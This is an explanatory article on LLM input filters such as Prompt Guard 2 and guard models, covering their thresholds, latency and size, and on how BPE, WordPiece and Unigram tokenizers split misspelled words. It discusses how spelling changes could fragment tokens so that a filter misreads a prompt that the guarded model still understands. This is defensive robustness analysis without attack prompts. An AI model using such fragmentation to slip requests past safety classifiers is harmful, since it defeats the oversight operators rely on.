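# Subword tokenization and the robustness of classifiers that filter LLM input

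## What an input filter is and why it is usually small

An input filter is a classifier that checks a prompt before a large language model (LLM) answers it. The LLM behind the filter is called the guarded model. Companies put input filters in front of chatbots and software agents to stop requests for harmful material and attacks on the model itself. The two common attacks are the jailbreak, a prompt written to override a model's safety training, and the prompt injection, an instruction planted in a web page or document for the model to read.

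Both the filter and the LLM receive text as numbers. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens (words, parts of words, single characters or bytes) and replaces each token with a number from a fixed vocabulary. Most tokenizers keep common words whole and split rare ones into several pieces, which is why the method is called subword tokenization. A typing error or a stray space can therefore change the numbers the filter receives, even when a human reader would hardly notice it.

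Slack, the workplace messaging service, runs checks of this kind before sending a request to the LLM, and may modify or block a request that fails them. Many products also screen the LLM's answer before returning it. Anthropic has added another check, in which its Claude models assess a conversation after they have replied. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, that check only marks conversations for later review without blocking them, so it is not an input filter.

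### From string to decision

Llama Prompt Guard 2 is a pair of small filters that Meta released in April 2025. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes both as fine-tuned versions of DeBERTa, Microsoft's family of text-processing neural networks. Meta's documentation page, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, shows the score for a harmless greeting, "Hello, world!", which is short enough to follow through the larger filter from start to finish.

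The filter starts with a string of characters, such as the 13 in *Hello, world!* The tokenizer splits it into pieces from its vocabulary, which might be *Hello*, a comma, *world* and an exclamation mark, and adds a marker at each end. It then replaces each piece with a whole number, the piece's position in the vocabulary. The base model of the larger version has a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, according to Microsoft's *mdeberta v3 base*. The numbers are only labels, so tokens 5,000 and 5,001 need not have anything in common, and the network no longer has direct access to the spelling.

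Each number selects one row of a large table, the embedding table. A row holds 768 values, and the network learned those values in training. The greeting is now a short stack of vectors, one per token. Twelve transformer layers process the stack, and in each layer the vector at every position takes in information from all the other positions. At the end a small output layer reads the vector at the opening marker, which by then reflects the whole string, and computes two numbers (logits), $z_b$ for "benign" and $z_m$ for "malicious". A standard formula, the softmax, turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

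$$p = \frac{e^{z_m}}{e^{z_b} + e^{z_m}}$$

For "Hello, world!" Meta gives a score of 0.001, which means the benign logit exceeds the malicious one by about 7. Finally, the filter flags the prompt if $p$ is at least a threshold $\tau$ and otherwise passes it to the guarded model. The sample code on Meta's model card, *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, picks the label with the larger logit, which is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5.

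The names of the two versions, 86M and 22M, understate their size because they leave out the embedding table, which maps token numbers to vectors, and count only the parameters of the transformer layers. The table adds 190 million parameters to the larger version. Microsoft's base model for the smaller version also has twelve layers, but it uses vectors of 384 values and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, so its table adds 48 million. The totals are about 276 million and 70 million, and in both versions more than two thirds of the parameters are in the embedding table.

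### Encoder classifiers and guard models

Prompt Guard 2 is an encoder classifier, a small bidirectional transformer that outputs a label and no text. "Bidirectional" means that each position can use the text both before and after it. Meta has used this design since the first Prompt Guard, which *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) introduced on the same 86M base. Interest in encoders for safety work then picked up with the release of ModernBERT, a newer encoder, as *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) recounts. Recent examples from other developers also have well under a billion parameters. The classifier in *Semalith v1.4* (2026) has 184 million, and the one in *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) has 0.3 billion.

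The alternative is a guard model, a generative language model trained to label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. Guard models usually have between one and a few tens of billions of parameters. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis in partnership with NVIDIA, includes Llama Guard 4 (12 billion), Qwen3Guard (8 billion), Granite Guardian 4.1 (8 billion) and gpt-oss-safeguard (20 and 120 billion). A guard model reads from left to right and writes its verdict one token at a time, much as a chatbot does. Some accept a safety policy in plain language along with the prompt, so an operator can change the rules without retraining the model.

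The two types are less distinct than they used to be. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes a generative model that is used like an encoder classifier. The software reads the logits for "yes" and "no" at a single position and converts them into a score, so the model never writes a sentence. Guard models have also shrunk. astroware's *HaloGuard 1.0-0.8B* has 0.8 billion parameters and labels only input prompts, while *HaloGuard 1.0-4B* is somewhat slower but has better recall.

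### Recall, false positives and the threshold

A filter can miss a harmful prompt or flag a harmless one. Recall is the share of harmful prompts it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so the filter catches more harmful prompts but also stops more innocent users.

Because harmful prompts are rare, a false-positive rate that sounds low can still produce many false alarms. Suppose that 1,000,000 prompts arrive and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, are harmful. A filter with 90% recall catches 900 of these. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it also wrongly flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless prompts, so about eleven in twelve of the 10,890 flagged prompts are harmless. At the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.1% for false alarms and correct flags to be roughly equal in number.

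A false alarm makes a model less useful to the person who triggers it. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that in June 2026 a writer asked Claude Fable 5, a new Anthropic model with strict safety filters, "What is protein?" and was switched to a less capable model. It adds that the same question got a normal response soon afterwards.

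For this reason developers often report recall at a fixed false-positive rate. They score a set of harmless prompts, set the threshold so that a stated share of them (often 1%) score above it, and then count how many harmful prompts also do. Chennabasappa and colleagues use a 1% rate for plain prompts. For filters that protect software agents, they instead set each filter's threshold at the point where false alarms reduce the agent's usefulness by 3%. An operator can also set two thresholds on the same score. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) uses one to flag a prompt and another to block it, both tuned on validation data.

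A threshold that works on one kind of text may fail badly on another. NeuralTrust's *Prompt Guard OSS Small* (2026) reports that the company's own small filter, which is unrelated to Meta's, has false-positive rates of 33.9% on harmless prompts that resemble attacks and 83.4% on the harmless part of another test set. NeuralTrust advises operators to recalibrate the threshold on their own traffic. Any recall figure therefore depends on the harmless text used to set the threshold, which will matter later, when the harmless text contains typing errors.

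### Why filters are small

A filter runs on every prompt, and the vast majority of prompts are harmless. Artificial Analysis calls it "a tax on every request" because it adds delay and cost without giving users anything they asked for. An operator can hide part of the delay by running the filter at the same time as the guarded model, and blocking a bad prompt early saves the cost of answering it. But the filter still has to be fast, and interactive products often aim for less than a tenth of a second.

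Prompt Guard 2 stays within that limit. Meta reports that the 86M version takes 92.4 milliseconds to classify 512 tokens on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre graphics processor, and the 22M version takes 19.3 milliseconds. Both versions are also small enough to run on an ordinary CPU.

Zaratiana and colleagues timed their encoder against three guard models on one A100. The figures are milliseconds per prompt, by length of prompt:

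| Filter | Type | Parameters | 64 tokens | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLiGuard | Encoder classifier | 0.3 billion | 26 | 43 | 73 |
| Qwen3Guard | Guard model | 4 billion | 421 | 428 | 454 |
| Qwen3Guard | Guard model | 8 billion | 426 | 455 | 486 |
| ShieldGemma | Guard model | 27 billion | 85 | 186 | 314 |

These are a developer's measurements of its own product, but the gap is too wide for that to explain much of it. Among the guard models, ShieldGemma is the largest and also the fastest, because it writes a single "Yes" or "No" while Qwen3Guard writes a structured verdict. The two sizes of Qwen3Guard take almost the same time. Some of the extra time that seems to come from model size therefore comes from writing a longer output. *GLiGuard* and Prompt Guard 2 86M have about the same total number of parameters, yet their reported times at 512 tokens differ by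 a factor of two on the same type of processor. Software and settings alone may explain a difference that large between publications.

A filter takes longer to respond when it writes out its reasoning. The detector in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) writes about 36 words of reasoning before the label, and a single request takes a median of 404 milliseconds. Faster serving software cut this to 293 milliseconds, still well above the target of 100. In large batches, the detector's throughput is equivalent to 37 milliseconds per prompt, but this doesn't shorten the wait for a user who needs one answer. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) measured up to 3.7 seconds for dedicated guard models and 7.88 seconds for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with instructions to reason first. Lightweight classifiers in the same comparison took less than 0.1 seconds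 but were somewhat less accurate.

Some prompts also take much longer to filter than the average suggests. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) reports a mean delay of 53 milliseconds for a filter that feeds text embeddings to a simple statistical classifier, but a 99th-percentile delay of 326 milliseconds. At a million prompts a day, about 10,000 prompts would take at least that long.

An operator may give up little accuracy on standard test sets in exchange for a small filter's speed. Zaratiana and colleagues report an average F1 (a measure that combines recall with the share of flagged prompts that are truly harmful) of 87.7 for their encoder on harmful prompts, against 89.4 for the best guard model in their comparison, which has 7 billion parameters. These scores average over the text in the test sets and do not isolate the effect of changing the spelling.

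Operators can combine checkers. In LlamaFirewall, Meta's open-source security framework, Prompt Guard 2 screens input first, using little compute, and a much larger LLM then audits what an agent is doing. In a published example, that audit took between 0.9 and 1.5 seconds per step. An operator might accept this delay for an agent that handles private data, but is unlikely to accept it for every message to a chatbot.

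Prompt Guard 2 also has a short window of 512 tokens. Meta recommends splitting longer prompts into segments and scanning them in parallel, which limits the delay but raises the chance of a false alarm. If each segment of a harmless document has a 1% chance of tripping the filter, and the segments behave independently, a ten-segment document has a chance of nearly 10%. A filter that instead cuts off the excess text can miss an attack there. Longer windows are available in larger filters. Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0* (2026) lists a window of 32,000 tokens for a model of 3.8 billion parameters. Because the limit is in tokens, the number of words that fit depends on how finely the tokenizer splits them.

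### Robustness

A filter is robust if it keeps the right label when the wording of a prompt changes but the meaning does not. "What time does the library open on Sunday?" and "What time does the libary open on Sunday?" mean the same thing, so a robust filter passes both. The definition requires the right label because a filter that called every prompt benign would never change its label, but it would miss every harmful prompt.

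The score can change without any loss of robustness. If the misspelling raised the score of the library question from 0.001 to 0.05, a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would still pass it. But a harmless prompt whose score rises past the threshold becomes a false positive, and a harmful prompt whose score falls below it lowers recall. Prompts that already score near the threshold are the most likely to cross it, so a filter can look stable on clear cases and still be fragile on borderline ones.

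An input filter and the model it guards receive the same string, but they differ in tokenizer, training and capacity. Meta, for example, offers Prompt Guard 2 as protection for its Llama 3 and Llama 4 models. The 86M version of the filter inherits its vocabulary from Microsoft's multilingual encoder, while the Llama models have their own tokenizers, so the filter and the guarded model may split the same misspelled word differently. Meta fine-tuned the filter to separate benign prompts from malicious ones, whereas it trained the Llama models to converse about almost anything. Llama 3.3 70B also has about 250 times as many parameters as the filter, even counting the filter's embedding table.

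If both programs misread a misspelled word, the filter may miss the request, but the guarded model is also less likely to act on it. If only the guarded model misreads it, the user gets a poor answer. The case that matters for safety is when the filter misreads the word but the guarded model interprets it correctly. Meta modified the tokenizer of Prompt Guard 2 to address this possibility. It is harder to establish how often this happens and how much of it is due to the tokenizer rather than the filter's training or size.

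## How subword tokenizers learn a vocabulary and split text

A subword tokenizer has a vocabulary and a rule for splitting new text into pieces from that vocabulary. A program builds the vocabulary from a large body of text before the network's training begins. The vocabulary normally stays fixed after that, because the network learns a separate embedding for each entry.

Nearly all current models use one of three tokenization algorithms: byte-pair encoding (BPE), WordPiece or Unigram. Hugging Face's *Tokenization algorithms*, a documentation page for a widely used language-model software library, ranks BPE as the most popular and Unigram second. BERT, Google's 2018 encoder, and the models derived from it use WordPiece.

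### Why subwords replaced whole words and characters

The simplest tokenizer gives every word its own number. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) reports that neural translation systems once worked this way, typically with 30,000 to 50,000 words. All other words became the same "unknown" token, so the network could not tell one unfamiliar name from another. Related words such as *dog* and *dogs* also got unrelated numbers.

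A longer word list helps only up to a point, because people keep coining words and the embedding table grows with every entry. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2 uses 768 values per token, so a list of a million words would need 768 million parameters for the table alone, almost three times as many as the entire filter has.

Splitting text into single characters avoids unknown words but makes the token sequence much longer. English words average about six characters, counting the space, so the 512-token window of Prompt Guard 2 would hold only about 85 words. The network would also have to assemble every word from letters, which mean very little on their own.

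Subwords are a compromise between whole words and single characters. Sennrich and colleagues argued that a good translator can often handle a new word by recognizing its parts, and they checked 100 rare words from their German training data to see how often this might apply. The sample included 56 compounds, 21 names, 6 loanwords and 5 words with an ending whose meaning is clear, such as the German for "sweetish".

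They then compared systems that translate English to German. On words that never occurred in the training data, a system that used only whole words had an F1 of zero, and their best single BPE vocabulary reached 33.6%. A system that looked up unknown words in a dictionary scored slightly higher, at 36.8%. On the larger group of rare words, however, BPE scored 41.8% and the dictionary system 36.8%. BPE used 90,000 vocabulary entries, while the dictionary system used 300,000 for English and 500,000 for German.

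Developers choose the vocabulary size. A larger vocabulary shortens the token sequence but needs a bigger embedding table. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) recommends between 8,000 and 32,000 entries. Multilingual models need more. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 tokenizers whose vocabularies range from 259 to over 256,000 entries.

### Byte-pair encoding

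Philip Gage published BPE in 1994 as a way to compress files. His program finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring bytes, replaces it everywhere with a byte that the file doesn't use, and repeats. In *banana* the pair *an* occurs twice, so if *Z* stands for *an*, the word shrinks to *bZZa*.

Sennrich and colleagues adapted this to cut up words. Their version merges letters into longer strings and keeps each merged string as a vocabulary entry. It learns the vocabulary in four steps:

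1. Count how often each word occurs in the training text, and write it as a series of letters with an end-of-word mark (here a dot, ·).
2. Count all pairs of neighbouring symbols, weighting each word by its frequency.
3. Merge the most frequent pair into a new symbol wherever it occurs, and add that symbol to the vocabulary.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the number of merges reaches a limit set in advance.

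The final vocabulary size is the number of starting symbols plus the number of merges. Pairs never cross word boundaries, so the program can work from a list of words and their frequencies without rereading the text.

Their paper illustrates the procedure with a training text of four words: *low* five times, *lower* twice, *newest* six times and *widest* three times. At the start, the pair *e* + *s* occurs nine times, six in *newest* and three in *widest*. The pairs *s* + *t* and *t* + · also occur nine times. The sample program settles a tie by taking the pair it came across first, which here is *e* + *s*. The first five merges are:

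| Merge | Pair | Count | New symbol | Words that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es | n e w es t · and w i d es t · |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est | n e w est · and w i d est · |
| 3 | est + · | 9 | est· | n e w est· and w i d est· |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | lo | lo w · and lo w e r · |
| 5 | lo + w | 7 | low | low · and low e r · |

The first five merges shorten the text from 95 symbols to 54 and expand the vocabulary from 11 symbols (ten letters and the end mark) to 16.

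To encode a new word, the tokenizer splits it into letters and applies the learned merges in the same order. The word *lowest* doesn't occur in the training text, but all five merges apply to it:

- start: l o w e s t ·
- after merge 1: l o w es t ·
- after merge 2: l o w est ·
- after merge 3: l o w est·
- after merge 4: lo w est·
- after merge 5: low est·

The result is two tokens, *low* and *est·*. A network that has learned about *low* from some words and *est·* from others may be able to work out *lowest*. The end mark shows that *est·* ends a word, while *est* without the mark could also come from *estate*.

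This split happens to match the grammar of English, but BPE chooses merges only by counting pairs. *Byte Pair Encoding is Suboptimal for Language Model Pretraining* (2020) observes that BPE often merges a common ending into the letters next to it even when the result has no meaning.

BPE also keeps symbols that it used only to build longer ones. In the example, *es* stays in the vocabulary although every *es* in the training text is now part of *est·*. Sennrich and colleagues found a similar leftover, *safeguar*, in their data. *Unsupervised Morphological Tree Tokenizer* (2024) calls such pieces "junk" tokens and notes that they can appear in the splits of other words.

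BPE also never undoes a merge, so once it joins two letters, neither can merge separately with the letter on its other side. *GreedTok Is a 0.3287-Approximation, and Greedy Tokenizers Lose Order $1/\log k$* (2026) illustrates this with the invented word *xaby*, which the two tokens *xa* and *by* would cover completely. If *ab* is frequent elsewhere, BPE merges *a* and *b* first, and neither *xa* nor *by* can then form in this word. The best merge for the corpus as a whole can therefore produce a poor split of a particular word.

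### WordPiece

Google first developed WordPiece for voice search in Japanese and Korean, and later used it in translation and in BERT. It builds a vocabulary by merging pairs, as BPE does, but ranks the pairs differently. In the usual account, which Hugging Face also gives, the score of a pair is

$$\text{score}(a,b)=\frac{\text{freq}(ab)}{\text{freq}(a)\times\text{freq}(b)}$$

The score is high when two symbols occur together more often than expected from their separate frequencies. In the four-word text above, ignoring each letter's position in its word, *e* + *s* scores 9 / (17 × 9), or about 0.06, because *e* is also common elsewhere. The pair *i* + *d* occurs three times, but neither letter occurs without the other, so it scores 3 / (3 × 3), or 0.33. WordPiece would therefore merge *id* first, whereas BPE begins with *es*.

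This account is partly a reconstruction because Google never released its code for training WordPiece, as Hugging Face's *WordPiece tokenization* points out. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* describes the goal a little differently, as choosing a vocabulary of fixed size that splits the training text into as few pieces as possible. People outside Google therefore can't be sure how it chose the original BERT's vocabulary, but the vocabulary and the rule for splitting text with it are public.

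The tokenizer splits a word by greedy longest match. It finds the longest vocabulary entry that matches the beginning of the word, cuts it off, and repeats with the rest. *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example *johanson*, which may become *johan* and *##son*. The prefix ## marks a piece from inside a word, so *son* and *##son* are separate vocabulary entries with separate embeddings.

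Greedy matching never revises a cut. Suppose a tokenizer has to split *unkind* and its vocabulary contains *un*, *unk*, *kind* and *ind* (the ## marks make no difference here). The longest entry that matches the start of the word is *unk*, which might be in the vocabulary because of *unknown*. The tokenizer takes it and is left with *ind*, so the result is *unk* + *ind*. The same vocabulary allowed a better split, *un* + *kind*, but taking *unk* first ruled it out.

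*DagoBERT* (2020), a study of how BERT handles prefixes and suffixes, reports that BERT makes cuts like this on real words, splitting *unallowed* into *una*, *##llo* and *##wed*. BERT's vocabulary contains both *un* and *allowed*, but *allowed* can only start a word because there is no *##allowed* token. The researchers tried several other ways of splitting such words and got the best results by putting a hyphen after the prefix, which let BERT receive *allowed* as a whole token.

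WordPiece doesn't keep the order of its merges, so it can split a word differently from BPE even when the two have the same vocabulary. Hugging Face's *WordPiece 標記化*, the Chinese edition of the course page, uses the example of *hugs* with a small vocabulary that contains *hu*, *hug*, *##s* and *##gs*. WordPiece takes the longest match first, which gives *hug* + *##s*. Replaying the merges in the order they were learned, as BPE does, joins *g* and *s* first and gives *hu* + *##gs*. The splitting rule can therefore be chosen separately from the vocabulary, and *Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction* (2024) notes that longest match works with any subword vocabulary.

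WordPiece also replaces a whole word with the unknown token if any part of the word has no matching vocabulary entry. Song and colleagues show this with a vocabulary that covers *a*, *##b* and *##c* but has no entry for a final *d*. The string *abcd* becomes one unknown token, even though the tokenizer had matched three of its four letters. BPE would mark only the unmatched character as unknown and keep the rest. One rare symbol inside a word is enough to trigger WordPiece's rule, but ordinary English words rarely do, since BERT's vocabulary includes all the letters.

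### Unigram

BPE and WordPiece build a vocabulary by adding tokens, while Unigram starts with more candidate tokens than it needs and removes the least useful ones. Unigram also gives every token a probability, which lets it compare different splits of a word. *Subword Regularization* (Kudo, 2018) introduced the method.

The model treats tokens as independent of each other, so the probability of a split is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

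$$P(x_1,\dots,x_k)=\prod_{i=1}^{k}p(x_i)$$

The tokenizer returns the split with the highest product. For *unkind*, suppose that $p(\text{un})=0.04$, $p(\text{kind})=0.02$, $p(\text{unk})=0.001$ and $p(\text{ind})=0.01$. Then

$$P(\text{un},\text{kind})=0.04\times0.02=8\times10^{-4}$$

$$P(\text{unk},\text{ind})=0.001\times0.01=10^{-5}$$

The split *un* + *kind* is 80 times as probable as *unk* + *ind*, the split that longest match chose, so Unigram chooses *un* + *kind*. Kudo also describes the rule in terms of compression, since the ideal code for a token of probability $p$ is $-\log_2 p$ bits long. With that code, *un* + *kind* takes 10.3 bits and *unk* + *ind* takes 16.6.

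BPE could produce either split, depending on the order of its merges. If it has already formed *un* and *ind*, the *k* between them joins whichever one BPE learned to merge it with first.

A long word has too many possible splits for the tokenizer to check them one by one. It uses dynamic programming instead, in a form known as the Viterbi algorithm. The tokenizer moves through the word from left to right and stores, for every prefix, only the best split found so far. If $B(j)$ is the best probability for the first $j$ letters, with $B(0)=1$, then

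$$B(j)=\max_{i<j}\; B(i)\times p(\text{letters } i+1 \text{ to } j)$$

where the maximum covers only strings that are in the vocabulary. If every single letter has a probability of 0.001, *unkind* works out like this:

| Prefix | Best last token | Best probability |
|---|---|---|
| u | u | 0.001 |
| un | un | 0.04 |
| unk | unk | 0.001 |
| unki | i | 0.000001 |
| unkin | n | 0.000000001 |
| unkind | kind | 0.0008 |

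In the last row, the tokenizer compares three options: *kind* after *un*, *ind* after *unk*, and *d* after *unkin*. It chooses *kind* as the best, then reads the tokens off backwards, *kind* first and then *un*. The low values for *unki* and *unkin* don't affect the result because the best split of the full word doesn't pass through those points. Longest match, by contrast, fixes *unk* as the first token before processing the rest of the word.

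The probabilities come from token counts in the training text, but counting tokens requires splitting the text, which in turn requires the probabilities. Kudo solves this with expectation-maximization (EM), a standard statistical method that alternates between estimating the counts and updating the probabilities. It starts with rough probabilities, considers all possible splits of each word, and counts every token in proportion to the probability of the splits that contain it. With the figures above, each *unkind* in the training text would add about 0.99 to the counts of *un* and *kind* and about 0.01 to those of *unk* and *ind*. EM then calculates new probabilities from the counts and repeats the procedure.

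After each round of EM, the program prunes the vocabulary. It estimates how much worse the model would fit the training text without each token, and in Kudo's example it keeps the 80% whose removal would worsen the fit most. Hugging Face illustrates this with a vocabulary for *hug*, *hugs*, *pug* and a few similar words. Removing *pu* barely worsens the fit, because *pug* can still be split into *p* + *ug*, but removing *ug* would affect three words. The program always keeps single characters, so it can still represent any word made of known characters.

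Kudo's paper only outlines the training procedure, and most developers rely on one complicated program to carry it out. *Which Pieces Does Unigram Tokenization Really Need?* (Land and Pinter, 2025) analyzes that program and finds that most of its settings make little difference. The number of starting candidates does matter. Ten times the target vocabulary size was enough, but results were markedly worse with far fewer. The program's default of one million candidates is only about four times the target for a multilingual vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, the size used by the larger Prompt Guard 2 model.

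Land and Pinter also compared Unigram with BPE. With vocabularies of about 32,000 tokens, Unigram needed 54.0 million tokens to encode the same text that took BPE 53.8 million, on average over six languages. But in English, Unigram split words at 61% of the boundaries between meaningful word parts, compared with 19% for BPE. However, *Unsupervised Morphological Tree Tokenizer* reports that Unigram tends to break short words such as *it* and *oil* into single letters.

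It is less clear whether more natural splits make a better network. Land and Pinter did not train language models on their vocabularies. Kudo trained translation systems and found that BPE and Unigram gave almost the same quality when each system received only one split per sentence. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on LLM Tokenizers* (2026) states that Unigram outperforms BPE on some tasks. None of these comparisons concerned safety filters, so they give no reason to assume that a Unigram filter is more accurate than a BPE filter.

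The choice hardly affects speed either, because even without optimization, tokenizing a prompt takes only a tiny fraction of the time a transformer needs to process it. Song and colleagues made WordPiece several times faster and give efficient methods for the other two.

### Spaces, bytes and SentencePiece

Most tokenizers split text into words, usually at spaces and punctuation, before applying any of these algorithms. This step, called pre-tokenization, keeps training fast but prevents any token from containing parts of two words. Altıntaş and colleagues note that *New York*, for example, cannot become one token however often it appears in the training text. According to *MinGram* (2026), some recent methods, including SuperBPE and BoundlessBPE, relax this restriction to get longer tokens.

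Pre-tokenization rules differ between models. GPT-2 always splits *we'll* into *we* and *'ll*, while the multilingual model BLOOM can keep it whole. GPT-4 splits long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 1337 becomes 133 and 7, while other models split every number into single digits. Many tokenizers also attach a space to the word that follows it, so *cat* in the middle of a sentence is a different token from *cat* at the beginning, which has no space before it.

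Developers also choose the starting symbols. If these are characters, the vocabulary has to include every character that might appear, and Unicode, the international standard for text, has well over 100,000. Developers often leave out the rare ones, which then become unknown tokens. The tokenizer for Google's T5 model, for example, cannot represent curly brackets, so T5 handles many programming languages badly.

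A byte-level vocabulary avoids this. Computers store text as bytes, usually in the UTF-8 encoding, and a byte has only 256 possible values. Plain English letters take one byte each, an *é* takes two, and most Chinese characters take three. If the vocabulary starts with all 256 bytes, the tokenizer can represent any text, and BPE can merge frequent sequences of bytes just as it merges letters. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens consists of the 256 bytes, 50,000 merges and a marker for the end of a text. Other tokenizers start from characters and use the 256 bytes only as a fallback for characters missing from the vocabulary. In both cases a rare character can still take up several tokens, but those tokens identify exactly which character it is.

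SentencePiece is a toolkit, although it is often listed as an algorithm. *SentencePiece* (Kudo and Richardson, 2018) describes a program that can train and run either BPE or Unigram. It does not implement WordPiece, which has a similar name and also came from Google. Unigram is the default, according to *Extending the Subwording Model of Multilingual Pretrained Models for New Languages* (2022), which may be why Song and colleagues and others use "SentencePiece" to mean Unigram. The distinction matters because Google's T5 and Gemma both have SentencePiece vocabularies, but T5 uses Unigram and Gemma uses BPE.

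SentencePiece's main contribution is its treatment of spaces. Japanese and Chinese don't put spaces between words, so a tokenizer that relies on spaces needs a separate word-splitting program for those languages. SentencePiece reads the raw text and treats the space as one more character, which it writes as ▁. In Kudo and Richardson's example, *Hello world.* becomes *Hello*, *▁wor*, *ld* and a full stop. Joining the tokens and turning ▁ back into a space restores the text exactly, except for some variant characters that SentencePiece standardizes by default before splitting.

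SentencePiece reads raw text, but Land and Pinter point out that it rejects candidate tokens with a space inside them, so it doesn't build tokens out of several words. For English, the result is much the same as splitting the text at spaces first.

### Canonical and non-canonical segmentations

A vocabulary usually allows many segmentations of the same string. With the 16 symbols from the BPE example, *low* can be written as *low*, *lo* + *w* or three single letters, and the ending *est·* can be written in four ways. That gives 3 × 4 = 12 segmentations of *lowest·*. The tokenizer returns only one of them, *low* + *est·*.

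In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) call the segmentation that the tokenizer normally produces canonical and all others non-canonical. The number of non-canonical segmentations grows exponentially with the length of the text. If each of 20 words had 12 segmentations, the whole text would have $12^{20}$, or about $4\times10^{21}$.

To the network, these are different inputs. Kudo lists several segmentations of "Hello World" with the token numbers from his vocabulary:

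| Segmentation | Length in tokens | Token numbers |
|---|---|---|
| ▁He + llo + ▁world | 3 | 579, 10115, 255 |
| ▁H + ello + ▁world | 3 | 320, 7363, 255 |
| ▁Hell + o + ▁world | 3 | 13586, 137, 255 |
| ▁H + el + l + o + ▁ + world | 6 | 320, 585, 356, 137, 7, 12295 |

The first three sequences have the same length but share only their last number, and the fourth has no 255 because it separates the space from *world*. A network can't tell from the numbers alone that all four stand for the same two words. It can learn this only from examples, and normal training provides very few because the tokenizer turns the same string into the same tokens every time. Some developers vary the segmentation during training to supply such examples. Unigram makes this easy because it already has a probability for every alternative.

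A misspelling such as *libary* is a different string from *library*, so the tokenizer gives it its own canonical segmentation. Like a misspelling, a non-canonical segmentation of *library* gives the network an unfamiliar series of tokens for a familiar word, but it preserves the spelling. An experiment on one of these cases is therefore only indirect evidence about the other.

The terms also apply to one tokenizer at a time. A filter's canonical segmentation of a text may be impossible for the guarded model if the model's vocabulary lacks some of the pieces.

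### Which filters use which algorithm

Developers who turn an existing model into a filter normally keep its tokenizer, because a new vocabulary would make the learned embedding table useless. A filter's base model is therefore good but not conclusive evidence of which tokenization algorithm the filter uses. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* names mDeBERTa-base (the multilingual version) and DeBERTa-xsmall as the base models of its two filters, but adds that Meta modified the tokenizer to resist fragmented tokens and inserted spaces.

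The name DeBERTa also covers models with different tokenizers. Microsoft's first version used byte-level BPE, and later versions switched to SentencePiece vocabularies of the Unigram type. The configuration files of Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M*, the first filter in the series, and the larger Prompt Guard 2 model both list the model as "deberta-v2", the software class for the later versions.

For the guard models in the table, the algorithm is inferred from the base family. Hugging Face lists Llama, Gemma and Qwen2 as BPE models, and Qwen3 continues the Qwen2 line. A guard model from the same family as the model it protects may therefore split a prompt in exactly the same way. A Prompt Guard filter, by contrast, uses a different algorithm from the Llama model it protects.

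| Family | Type | Base model | Algorithm | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters built on BERT or DistilBERT | Encoder classifier | BERT | WordPiece | Hugging Face, for the base models |
| Prompt Guard | Encoder classifier | mDeBERTa | Unigram, through SentencePiece | Inference from the base model |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Encoder classifier | mDeBERTa-base, DeBERTa-xsmall | Unigram, through SentencePiece, with changes by Meta | Inference from the base models |
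| Llama Guard | Guard model | Llama | BPE | Inference from the base family |
| ShieldGemma | Guard model | Gemma | BPE | Inference from the base family |
| Qwen3Guard | Guard model | Qwen3 | BPE | Inference from Qwen2 |

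## How a small change of spelling changes the tokens

A subword tokenizer matches exact strings, so if one letter of a familiar word changes, the word no longer matches its vocabulary entry. The tokenizer then covers the word with shorter entries instead. A word is fragmented when it is split into more tokens than its usual form, and those tokens are less meaningful.

The BPE example with five merges shows how this happens. That tokenizer splits *lowest* into *low* and *est·*, where the dot marks the end of the word. Suppose someone types *lowset* instead. The tokenizer starts from single letters and applies the same merges in the same order:

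- start: l o w s e t ·
- after merge 1 (e + s): no change, because *s* now comes before *e*
- after merges 2 and 3: no change, because both build on *es*
- after merge 4: lo w s e t ·
- after merge 5: low s e t ·

Swapping two neighbouring letters turned two tokens into five. The token *est·* was a good hint that the word is a superlative, but *s*, *e* and *t* occur in thousands of unrelated words.

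Token-edit distance measures the change as the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one token sequence into another. Turning *low* + *est·* into the five tokens of *lowset* takes four edits, one to replace *est·* with *s* and three to insert *e*, *t* and the end mark. Three edits can't be enough, because the three extra tokens already require three insertions and *est·* must also be removed.

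The distance depends heavily on where the error falls:

| Spelling | Tokens | Number of tokens | Token-edit distance from *lowest* |
|---|---|---|---|
| lowest | low, est· | 2 | 0 |
| loweest | low, e, est· | 3 | 1 |
| lwest | l, w, est· | 3 | 2 |
| lowst | low, s, t, · | 4 | 3 |
| lowset | low, s, e, t, · | 5 | 4 |

All four misspellings are minor slips to a human reader. The doubled *e* does little harm because the merges on both sides of it still apply, while the swap prevents the first merge in the chain that builds *est·*.

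The same happens with larger vocabularies. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) describes an experiment in which small errors split words that are normally a single token into two to five tokens. *Development* without its *p* became *de*, *vel* and *oment*. With an extra *f* in the middle, it became *dev*, *elf*, *op* and *ment*. *Elf* is an unrelated word, so fragmentation can give the network misleading tokens as well as uninformative ones.

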